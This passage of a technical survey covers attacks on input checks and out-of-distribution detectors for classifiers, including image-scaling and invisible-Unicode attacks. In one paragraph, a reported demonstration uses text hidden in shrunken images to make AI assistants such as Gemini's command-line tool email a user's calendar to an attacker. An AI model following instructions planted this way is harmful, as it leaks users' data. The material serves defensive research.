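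To build an attack image, the attacker takes a source picture S, such as a cat, and a target picture T, such as a small picture of a dog, and solves

minimise ‖Δ‖² such that every pixel of scale(S + Δ) is within τ of T

where Δ is the change to the source and τ is a small tolerance. The attacker has to know the scaling method and the final size, and can work out both by sending test images. No knowledge of the classifier is necessary.

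Quiring and colleagues ran the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a random target from another class, at scaling factors from 2 to 10. They tested three widely used imaging libraries and classified the shrunken pictures with VGG19, a standard network. The attack produced the target's class every time, except with one method in the Pillow library, where it succeeded for 87% of the pairs. They also showed attack images to 36 people, who missed most of those made for the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries when the scaling factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, people always saw the hidden picture, because Pillow widens its window as the scaling factor grows, so the attacker must alter far more pixels.

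One defence is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block. If a 4 × 4 block has fifteen white pixels (255) and one black pixel (0), a viewer sees something close to white. Nearest-neighbour scaling may output 0, but area scaling outputs 239. To get 0 from the average, the attacker has to blacken the whole block. Quiring and colleagues designed new attacks against area scaling. All of them produced the target's class, but the target was always visible in the large image.

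The other defence repairs the image before scaling by replacing each pixel that the scaling method will read with the median of the neighbouring pixels that it won't read. After this repair, the network assigned none of the earlier attack images to their target class, and it gave at least 99.6% of them the original picture's label. For unmodified pictures the figure was between 98.9% and 99.6%, so the repair has little effect on ordinary users. An attacker who knew about the repair succeeded only when free to change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left obvious traces.

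Few defences against a knowledgeable attacker work this well. Quiring and colleagues credit the simplicity of scaling, a short formula that people can analyse completely, unlike a neural network. But the defence counts as successful if a viewer would notice the attack. If nobody looks at the uploads, the attacker can upload an undisguised picture of a dog. The defence matters when a moderator or another program inspects the large image and the model classifies the small one.

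*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) proposes methods to detect images that an attacker has altered, whether throughout or only in places. Preventing the attack seems preferable where possible, since a system that only detects it must still handle the rejected photo.

These attacks also work on recent systems. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) demonstrated them on several assistants that accept images, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. The hidden picture contained text instead of an animal, because these assistants follow written instructions. In the command-line tool, the text caused the assistant to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address, and the tool was configured to approve such actions without asking the user. Vertex AI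 Studio, another Google product, showed the user the large image even though the model received the small one.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If shrinking is unavoidable, the user should see the version the model receives. A classifier with a fixed input size has to shrink most photos, so it makes sense for the cat/dog service to use area scaling and then run all further checks, and any human review, on the 224 × 224 result.

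### Characters that people cannot see

Text has the same weakness, because a reader sees shapes on a screen and a model receives numbers. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, includes invisible characters, letters from different alphabets that look identical, and control characters that reverse or delete displayed text. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used all of these to attack text models. One message appeared on screen as an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the digits were stored as 4321 and appeared as 4321 in the French translation.

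Boucher and colleagues chose where to insert the characters with a search that needed only the model's outputs. The insertions lowered a filter's toxicity score for one insult from 96.8% to 8.2%. They also lowered another model's confidence that two sentences contradicted each other from 99.8% to 0.3%. The researchers report that a single inserted character can considerably reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and that three are enough to break most models. The commercial systems they tested included products from Google and Microsoft.

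*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested invisible and look-alike characters in text messages and found that both kinds arrived intact and looked normal on Android and iOS.

A filter can delete invisible characters, but a complete list of them is hard to compile. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 that could harm text models. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and 130 had no visible effect. A filter with only the first list would miss at least 106 of these. Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it.

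Deleting all invisible characters would damage ordinary messages. Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters apart, and many emoji consist of several symbols with an invisible joiner between them. Look-alike characters are no easier to handle. Unicode's normal forms can turn wide Latin letters into standard ones, but they keep the Cyrillic "а" separate from the Latin "a" because these are different letters. A service for English messages could reject any word that mixes the two alphabets, but a service with Russian customers would need to be more careful. Boucher and colleagues also suggest drawing the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition. This gives the model what a person would see, but it takes longer, and the recognition software makes mistakes.

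The harm done by invisible characters depends on the model. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many large language models still performed well when invisible characters outnumbered visible ones several times over. Smaller classifiers may fail under such conditions. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked Laya, an open model that chooses among options listed by the caller. Their fine-tuned version lost 72% of its correct answers when they inserted an invisible space after every character. The loss grew with the number of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and Laya reads at most 512 of them. A language model wrote and labelled all 566 test items, so the figure may not hold for real messages.

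Khan and P then used only some of their attacks to build a sanitiser, a program that cleans text before it reaches the model. It reduced the success of those attacks by 72%, but reduced the success of sentence attacks it was not designed for by only 27%. Some of those sentences claimed that a senior reviewer had already confirmed a certain label. Claims like this made the fine-tuned model give the attacker's chosen label on 37.5% of the items it otherwise got right. They contain no strange characters, and a real customer might write something similar, so a rule about form provides no basis for rejecting them.

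### How many well-formed pictures there are

A form check can guarantee that every input to the model has the expected type, size and range, and that its fields agree with each other. If the last step is done properly, the check also guarantees that the reviewer and the model receive the same input. These guarantees are enough to stop truncated files, many attacks on parsers, and images that change when software shrinks them, but they don't limit what an image can show.

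An 8-bit colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so 256^150,528 different images are well-formed. Nearly all of them look like static. The scanned invoice is also well-formed once the software has shrunk it to this size, and so is every adversarial example of this size. If an attacker may change each value in a dog photo by at most one step, the photo has up to 3^150,528 well-formed variants. A rule on form cannot pick out the harmful ones, since camera noise changes pixel values by similar amounts.

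The canonical form might remove some of these changes, for example by storing fewer colours. Some detectors also compare the model's predictions on the original input and on a simplified copy, which tests the model's behaviour rather than the input's form.

### Fields that depend on each other

The columns in a table of data often have known relations that an input check can test. Suppose a traffic record has 1 to 1,000 packets, a whole-number mean packet size of 1 to 1,500 bytes, and a total of 1 to 1,500,000 bytes. These ranges alone allow 2.25 trillion different records. If the total must also equal the number of packets times the mean size, only 1.5 million of those records are valid, or one in every 1.5 million.

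Checking that a record's columns are consistent with each other limits an attacker. Consider a classifier that flags a connection as malicious if total bytes / 1,000 − mean size / 100 is greater than 2. A connection with 50 packets of 100 bytes has a total of 5,000 bytes and a score of 5 − 1 = 4, so the classifier flags it. Without the form check, an attacker could lower the score to 1 by changing the mean size to 400. But 50 packets of 400 bytes make 20,000 bytes, not 5,000, so the check rejects the record. If the attacker corrects the total as well, the score rises to 20 − 4 = 16 and the classifier still flags the connection.

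The attacker can still send the same 5,000 bytes as 10 packets of 500. The relation then holds, the score is 5 − 5 = 0, and the connection passes. The rule reduces the number of possible records by a factor of 1.5 million, but it doesn't prevent the attack, which remains possible as long as any remaining record both serves the attacker's purpose and gets the wrong label.

Published attacks use the same approach with real constraints. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto and colleagues (2023) developed an attack that accounts for the special features of tabular data, and tested it in ten scenarios across three datasets and three types of model. It outperformed the best earlier attacks and was up to five times more efficient. *TabularBench* (2024) uses this attack, which combines gradients with a search, as its standard test of tabular models. Testing a model only with records that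 break the field relations would make it look safer than it is, because an attacker who knows the relations can satisfy them.

Constraints on input fields help most when the attacker cannot set those fields directly. If the network operator measures the traffic itself, the attacker has to send real packets to change a record, and some attacks may not work if satisfying a rule requires, for example, ten large packets. How hard a rule is to satisfy therefore depends on where the data comes from as well as on the arithmetic.

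### Asking whether the picture belongs to the task

No rule on form excludes the invoice, so researchers have built automated validators to check whether an image belongs to the task. Most of this work comes from software testing, where programs generate images that a classifier gets wrong. A tester needs to know whether such an image still shows, for example, a digit, because if it doesn't, the wrong label isn't evidence that the classifier fails to recognise digits.

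*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with the judgement of 220 people. Each validator uses a network that learned to compress and rebuild the training images, and rejects any picture that the network rebuilds badly. On handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average.

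Some of the results behind the average are odd. One generator produced handwritten digits on backgrounds that were not quite black. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 pictures that people accepted, and it accepted all 18 that people rejected. On the ImageNet pictures, both validators accepted everything, so their 87% agreement is no better than having no validator. Riccio and Tonella suggest that a network trained on such varied photographs can rebuild almost any image, even an incoherent one, from small visual features.

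Two people judged each picture, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the pictures on which the two judges disagreed. For house numbers, this removed between 24% and 32% of the pictures, depending on the generator, so the 78% leaves out many of the doubtful cases.

In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator directly on human judgements and compared it with six others, using an enlarged set of ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often some of the validators agreed with people. DeepSVDD measures distance from the training data, and GPT-5.1 is a general-purpose language model that was given a written definition of a valid image. The last column covers pictures from a generator that supplied none of the trained validator's training examples.

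| Dataset | SelfOracle | DeepSVDD | GPT-5.1 | DEEPNAQQAL | DEEPNAQQAL, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.4% | 82.6% | 78.2% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SVHN | 75.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | 93.9% | 68.4% | 92.2% | 96.1% | 92.9% |

Human labels help, but they have to cover the kinds of invalid picture that will arrive. On ImageNet pictures from one new generator, DEEPNAQQAL's agreement was only 77.3%. The tests were also narrow, since they used only pictures that the classifier got wrong, all of which started from the digit 5 or a pizza. They give no false alarm rate for ordinary uploads, which an operator would need to know before putting such a validator in front of the cat/dog model.

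## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

A scanned invoice sent to a pet photo classifier passes every check on the input's form, so the system also needs a way to compare it with the photos the classifier was trained on. Most out-of-distribution detectors do this by reducing numbers the classifier already computes to a single score.

### What the detector has to decide

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as deciding whether each new input x comes from P_in, the distribution of the training inputs. In the formulas below, as before, a higher score S(x) means a more unusual input.

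Taken literally, this definition would make a cat photographed with a new camera OOD. In experiments, however, the OOD inputs usually come from an unrelated source that shares no labels with the training data, so published results mostly measure how well a detector finds inputs from new classes. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark by that name, calls OOD inputs near if they differ from the training data only in their class, and far if they also look obviously different. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are near.

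Open-set recognition is almost the same task as OOD detection. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines it with familiar categories, used for training, and novel ones that appear only in the test. The system gives each test input a familiarity score. According to RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, the two tasks differ mainly in emphasis, since open-set recognition is about unseen classes and OOD detection is also about corrupted or unusual samples. Researchers often create the novel categories by leaving some classes of a single dataset out of training. For example, they might train a pet classifier on a photo collection without its rabbits, then include the rabbits in the test.

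Outlier detection starts without a clean training set. For example, a developer may have 10,000 pet photos with some invoices mixed in and want to remove the invoices. The detectors described here need a clean dataset to define what is normal, so a developer may have to remove outliers first.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector scores an input by the negative of the model's confidence, S(x) = −max p(k). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". A handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so the detector still reached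 an AUROC of 90% on this noise.

Confidence can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when its value is misleading. It worked less well when out-of-distribution inputs resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, and confidence separated the articles from tweets with an AUROC of 80%. For weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers, the AUROC was only 61%.

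ODIN, a method that RBC Borealis describes, divides the logits by a large constant before softmax and alters the input slightly to raise the confidence. The alteration tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution inputs. The division can change how a model ranks inputs by confidence only if the model has more than two labels. ODIN needs some OOD examples to choose the constant and the size of the alteration.

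Other scores use the logits directly and so keep information that softmax discards. The maximum-logit score is S(x) = −max z_k. The energy score is

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where the part after the minus sign is called log-sum-exp. The full formula also has a temperature, here set to 1. The table compares two inputs to the cat/dog classifier.

| Logits for "cat" and "dog" | Confidence | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
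|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.982 | 5 | 5.02 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.982 | 2 | 2.02 |

Energy distinguishes these two inputs even though their confidence is the same. The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp, which is −0.02 for both inputs because the subtraction cancels the difference in their overall logit levels. If nearly all pet photos have a log-sum-exp above 4, a detector that uses energy should reject the second input.

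*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number. The log-sum-exp values were 11.19 for the test picture and 7.11 for the house number.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs. For a cat photo, each training step raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit by the same amount. If the logits move from 0 and 0 to 2 and −2, log-sum-exp rises from 0.69 to 2.02, so energy falls. This explains why pet photos end up with low energy, but it doesn't guarantee higher energy for an invoice. The energy level is partly a by-product of training, because the training loss depends only on the gaps between logits and would be the same if every logit were 100 higher.

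The paper's results are favourable but uneven. For the CIFAR-10 network, the energy score reduced the miss rate at 95% from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the datasets of house numbers and texture images.

The maximum logit and log-sum-exp differ by at most log K, where K is the number of labels. This is 0.69 for two labels and 6.9 for a thousand. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposes the maximum logit because novel inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and hence smaller logits. It also reports that better training for the ordinary classification task improved open-set results, and made even plain confidence competitive with, or better than, specialised open-set methods. All these scores need only the classifier's output, and they add almost nothing to its running time, except for ODIN, which also alters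 the input.

### Distances between features

The last layer of a network computes the logits from a list of numbers called features. The features of two similar pictures are usually close together, so a detector can measure how far a new picture's features lie from those of the training data.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the shape of each class's cloud of features into account. They compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

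S(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the feature vector of x. Suppose the pet model has two features, with means of (2, 3) for cats and (12, 9) for dogs. Each feature has a variance of 4 and the covariance between them is 3, so they tend to rise and fall together. For a picture that lies u and v away from a class mean, the formula becomes (4u² − 6uv + 4v²) / 7.

| Input | Features | Distance to cat mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cats | To dogs |
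|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | (4, 5) | 2.83 | 8/7 = 1.14 | 128/7 = 18.29 |
| Invoice | (4, 1) | 2.83 | 56/7 = 8.00 | 128/7 = 18.29 |

The cat photo and the invoice are the same straight-line distance from the cat mean. But the cat photo differs from the mean in the usual direction, with both features higher, while the invoice has one higher and one lower. As a result, the cat photo scores 1.14 and the invoice scores 8.00. If the features of cats followed a Gaussian distribution, only 1.8% of cat photos would score 8 or more.

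Lee and colleagues extended the basic distance by altering the input slightly, as in ODIN, and combining distances from several layers. They tested a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD inputs. The miss rate was 67.5% for confidence, 45.5% for the basic distance and 3.6% for the full method. But to reach 3.6%, they tuned the settings on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the same OOD source they then tested on, which an operator who doesn't know what will arrive cannot do. They therefore also tried tuning with adversarial examples instead of OOD data.

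Sun and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption and found that the features of each class did not follow a normal distribution. Their nearest-neighbour detector does not need this assumption. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to every training vector. The score is the distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z is the scaled vector of the new input and z_(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour. A k above 1 protects against errors in the training data. If one invoice has slipped in among the pet photos, a detector with k = 1 would find every similar invoice familiar. With k = 50, the value Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, it would take about 50 such invoices.

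The comparison uses the same CIFAR-10 network for every method. The table gives miss rates at 95% for two of the five out-of-distribution datasets, and the average over all five.

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

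Energy and Mahalanobis distance have nearly the same average, but energy is better at detecting scenes and Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting house numbers, so the choice between them depends on which inputs an operator expects. The nearest-neighbour method has the best average but is not the best on either dataset.

The distance score also works better with a network trained to group pictures of the same class closely together. With such a network, its average miss rate was 11.1%, though the near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 remained much harder, at 38.8%. Sun and colleagues also report that the distance worked poorly on ordinary features without the scaling.

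### What the logits leave out

A pet classifier with 512 features and two logits discards most of the information in its features, which can change in at least 510 independent directions without affecting either logit. An invoice may therefore have very unusual features but the same logits as a cat, 5 and 1. The energy score is computed only from the logits, so it would be the same for both images.

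Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two kinds of information by adding an imaginary extra class. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the directions in which the features of the training data vary most. Together these make up the principal space.
2. Measure the part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside this space. Its length is the residual.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get a virtual logit. The constant makes the average virtual logit equal to the average maximum logit on training data.
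4. Apply softmax to the real logits and the virtual one together. The share of the virtual class is the score.

Suppose the maximum logit averages 5 on pet photos and the residual averages 2.5, so α is 2. A typical cat photo with logits of 5 and 1 and a residual of 2.5 has a virtual logit of 5, and its score is exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(1) + exp(5)) = 0.50. An invoice with the same real logits but a residual of 4 has a virtual logit of 8 and a score of 0.95. Wang and colleagues show that the ViM score ranks inputs in the same order as the virtual logit minus log-sum-exp, which is the energy plus a term for unusual features.

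Setting up ViM requires the training data, but scoring an input afterwards adds only about as much computation as the network's last layer. With one ImageNet network, ViM averaged 90.9% AUROC on four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. The residual alone detected textures well but was weaker on photographs of plants and animals, where small differences between classes matter.

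Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O for these tests, a set of 17,632 varied pictures that people had checked one by one. The best of nine detectors beat the average of all nine by 5.6 points of AUROC on this set and by 10.5 points on the texture set, so a high score on textures may mainly show that a method suits textures.

### Training with outliers

All the scores so far can work with an existing classifier. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changes the classifier itself. The developer collects pictures that don't belong to the task and trains on them alongside the normal data. The loss has two parts:

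loss = average of −log p(y) over training photos + λ · average of H over outliers

Here λ is a weight, not the detector's threshold, and H = −(log p(1) + … + log p(K)) / K. The first part rewards correct labels. The second is lowest when every label gets the same share, so it trains the model to give outliers nearly equal shares across labels. If the invoice gets shares of 0.982 and 0.018, H is 2.02, and it falls to 0.69 when both shares are 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

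Exposing a classifier to outliers during training differs from adding an "other" label because the set of answers stays the same and the detector still scores inputs by the classifier's confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, exposure to a large collection of pictures from the web raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. A text classifier for film reviews improved from 61.6% to 89.3%.

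A model may learn to recognise only the outliers it was trained on. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of input. Varied real pictures worked better. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs, which looked nothing like those photographs. But a large web collection may well include pictures similar to those in the other tests, so the gains could be smaller for applications whose out-of-distribution inputs are more unusual.

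Outliers may also force the network to keep information it would otherwise throw away. RBC Borealis gives the example of a classifier for jungles, deserts and snow that keeps only the average colour of each picture. No score based on its features could distinguish a white house from a snowy scene. Li and colleagues criticise OOD detection more broadly for depending on the classifier's features in this way.

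Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. They added a second loss term that penalises in-distribution photos with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. The average miss rate for CIFAR-10 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for the original form of outlier exposure and 33.0% for energy without extra training. The developer has to retrain the model with a collection of outliers, after removing any cats and dogs from it.

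### Setting the threshold

An operator can choose the threshold without any OOD examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to do this with nearest-neighbour distances. The operator selects an acceptable false alarm rate α, computes the score of each of n reference inputs, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 pet photos and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score, and the detector rejects any input with a higher score.

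The reference photos should preferably be ones the network did not see in training, since networks often fit their training data unusually well. Using more photos also tends to bring the actual false alarm rate closer to the intended 5%. With 1,000 photos, the rate will typically be within 0.7 percentage points of 5%. With 100 photos, the typical error is 2.2 points, so a service that planned to reject 5% of its ordinary pictures might easily reject 7%.

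The method controls only false alarms. It doesn't predict how many invoices will pass, because the calculation used no invoices. It also assumes that future pet photos will resemble the reference photos. If users switch to night cameras, the scores of ordinary cat photos may rise, and the detector may reject far more than 5% of them. The operator can repeat the calculation with recent photos if someone first removes the stray inputs.

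### Using the names of the labels

Image-text models use the meaning of label names, whereas a standard classifier treats "cat" only as label number one. CLIP, the best-known image-text model in this field, learned from captioned pictures to turn pictures and text into vectors that point in similar directions when the text suits the picture. The developer supplies the label names, and the model measures the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each name's vector.

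*In or Out?* describes a detector of this kind, maximum concept matching, which applies softmax to the similarities and treats a high maximum as a sign that the input is familiar. It requires no training on pet photos. Suppose a cat photo has similarities of 0.29 to "cat" and 0.21 to "dog", and an invoice has 0.18 and 0.17. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.05 and then applying softmax gives a maximum of 0.83 for the photo and 0.55 for the invoice. But a picture with similarities of 0.17 and 0.09 would also get 0.83, so with only two labels the method has the same weakness as ordinary confidence.

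The developer can reduce this weakness by adding negative names, which describe things outside the label set. The score is then the sum of the real labels' softmax probabilities. The table continues the example with invented similarity values.

| Picture | "cat" | "dog" | "document" | "car" | Share of "cat" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Invoice | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

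The word "document" replaces the collection of invoices that outlier exposure would use. This takes little effort, but how well it works depends on what the image-text model learned and which names are chosen. "Sofa" would be a bad negative name for this service because many ordinary photos show a cat on a sofa. An unusual kind of input might match none of the negative names and still slightly resemble "cat".

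Some detectors also adapt the text to the task through prompt tuning, which replaces the fixed words around a label name with vectors learned from training pictures. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) includes one such detector, LoCoOp, in its comparisons, along with maximum concept matching.

### Results on ImageNet

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) has the most useful recent comparison of detectors for ordinary classifiers. It tests 15 existing methods and its own new method on the OpenOOD benchmark, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data. The near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are OpenImage-O, textures, and iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals. The paper runs every detector on four backbones, the networks that turn a picture into features. Two are convolutional (ResNet-50 and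 RegNet) and two are transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).

The table shows average AUROC in per cent, with near-OOD results before the slash and far-OOD results after it. GEN measures how evenly the softmax values are spread. SCALE rescales the activations in a late layer before computing its score, and CADRef measures how an input's features deviate from those of its predicted class.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
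|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.0 / 85.2 | 82.6 / 91.7 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 / 89.6 | 88.2 / 95.5 | 68.3 / 83.5 | 75.7 / 84.8 |
| Energy | 75.9 / 89.5 | 88.5 / 95.7 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 / 90.2 | 83.4 / 97.3 | 74.1 / 90.8 | 71.6 / 89.4 |
| ViM | 72.1 / 92.7 | 83.9 / 96.6 | 77.0 / 92.8 | 75.2 / 93.2 |
| SCALE | 81.4 / 96.5 | 86.1 / 96.0 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 68.6 / 72.8 |
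| GEN | 76.9 / 89.8 | 89.2 / 96.5 | 76.3 / 91.3 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| CADRef | 79.7 / 96.3 | 83.6 / 96.3 | 78.1 / 92.3 | 78.2 / 92.5 |
| TriScore | 75.0 / 85.0 | 85.1 / 93.4 | 73.4 / 86.6 | 76.5 / 86.2 |

Near-OOD inputs were harder for every detector in the table on every backbone. The ranking of detectors depends heavily on the backbone. Averaged over near- and far-OOD inputs, SCALE ranked first on ResNet-50 but 14th of 16 on ViT-B/16. Energy clearly beat confidence on RegNet, as in the original energy paper, but was 11 points worse than confidence on near-OOD inputs with ViT-B/16. ASH, another method that modifies activations, had an average AUROC of 87.0% on ResNet-50 but 45.6% on Swin-T, which is worse than guessing. Developers should therefore test detectors on the network they will deploy, even if a paper reports excellent results on another one.

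To catch 95% of the iNaturalist pictures, the best detector on each backbone had to wrongly reject between 1.8% and 18.0% of ordinary pictures. The range was higher for the near-OOD sets, at 34.5% to 49.2% for NINCO and 58.9% to 82.2% for SSB-Hard. No service could turn away that many genuine users, so in practice it would have to accept many near-OOD inputs.

Gursoy and Mansard have an interest in their own method doing well, but they report that seven existing detectors have a higher average AUROC than it does on these ordinary tests, which makes their figures more credible. They compared only methods that work with an unchanged classifier and need no OOD data, which excludes outlier exposure and CLIP-based detectors. The Mahalanobis score is also missing, so the table cannot show whether any of these would do better.

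Speed and memory use may determine the choice between detectors with similar results. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit took 19 seconds, ViM 46, TriScore 65 and the nearest-neighbour search 380. For ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour search must also store 1.28 million feature vectors, which take 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes depending on the backbone. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds, so a carefully built system could probably be faster.

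These results leave out covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues also ran "full-spectrum" tests, in which a detector must accept covariate-shifted pictures of the known classes. They found this a serious challenge for all current approaches, although training on artificially varied pictures helped.

### Combining three signals in TriScore

Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore for inputs that deceive a single score. It combines three measurements:

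- Energy, after subtracting each label's average logit, because some labels get high logits on almost any picture.
- The fragility of the decision. TriScore compares the lead of the top logit over the next four with how quickly that lead shrinks when the features change.
- The change in the softmax values when the software mirrors the picture or crops it to 90% of its size.

TriScore expresses each of three measurements in standard deviations from its average on at most 5,000 ordinary pictures. It then takes a weighted average, giving more weight to measurements that further exceed their usual upper limits. For example, if the values are 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0 and their limits are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the excesses are 0, 2.0 and 0.5. TriScore divides these by 0.6 and applies softmax, which gives weights of 0.03, 0.89 and 0.07. The final score is 2.33, whereas a plain average would be 1.33. One very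 unusual measurement can therefore cause an input to be flagged even if the other two look normal.

Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore on adversarial images made with ten attacks that targeted only the classifier. Most of the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four backbones, between 62.1% and 72.0%, but it led the next best method by at most 1.7 points. To catch 95% of the adversarial images, it would have to reject between 71% and 89% of ordinary ones. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who takes the detector into account.

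Some of the improvement comes from combining different kinds of evidence. A mixture of GEN, nearest neighbours and confidence had an average AUROC of 66.8% on the same attacks, slightly above TriScore's 65.8%. But it needs the large store of training features, and on its worst backbone it was one percentage point below TriScore.

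## What out-of-distribution detectors miss without any attacker

Every detector in the ImageNet comparison missed many near-OOD inputs, although nobody had designed those inputs to fool it. Li and colleagues argue that a better formula will not solve this problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training on cats and dogs rewards a classifier for learning whatever separates cats from dogs, and for nothing else.
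2. Its features may therefore be nearly the same for an input from a new class as for a cat or a dog.
3. Its uncertainty is about which label is right, which is a different matter from whether the input belongs to the task.
4. A detector that works only from these features or logits will therefore make errors that no change to its score can remove.

The argument shows that such errors can occur, but only experiments can show how common they are.

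### When a dog has the features of a cat

Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled about 95% of the test pictures correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

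A network with 1,000 labels has to learn many more distinctions than one with only a few, but its features for in-distribution and OOD pictures can still overlap. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from four ImageNet networks, using examples of both kinds of picture. A deployed detector has no such examples, so they treat the result as the best that any feature-based score could achieve. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because a curved boundary can sometimes separate features that a straight one cannot.

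Irrelevant features also make detection worse. If 30 of the pet model's 512 features differ between invoices and pets, the other 482 still contribute to the distance and can hide the difference. When Li and colleagues used the OOD pictures to decide how many principal components of the features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 components that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the 1,000 labels, made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

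*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar loss in a different kind of detector. Balachandran measured how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off, in 19 settings across seven datasets. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels distinguished familiar from new inputs using these measurements, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to in-distribution data did as well. Since the measurements mostly retained the information needed to distinguish the inputs, these results support Li and colleagues' claim about irrelevant features more than their claim about overlapping ones.

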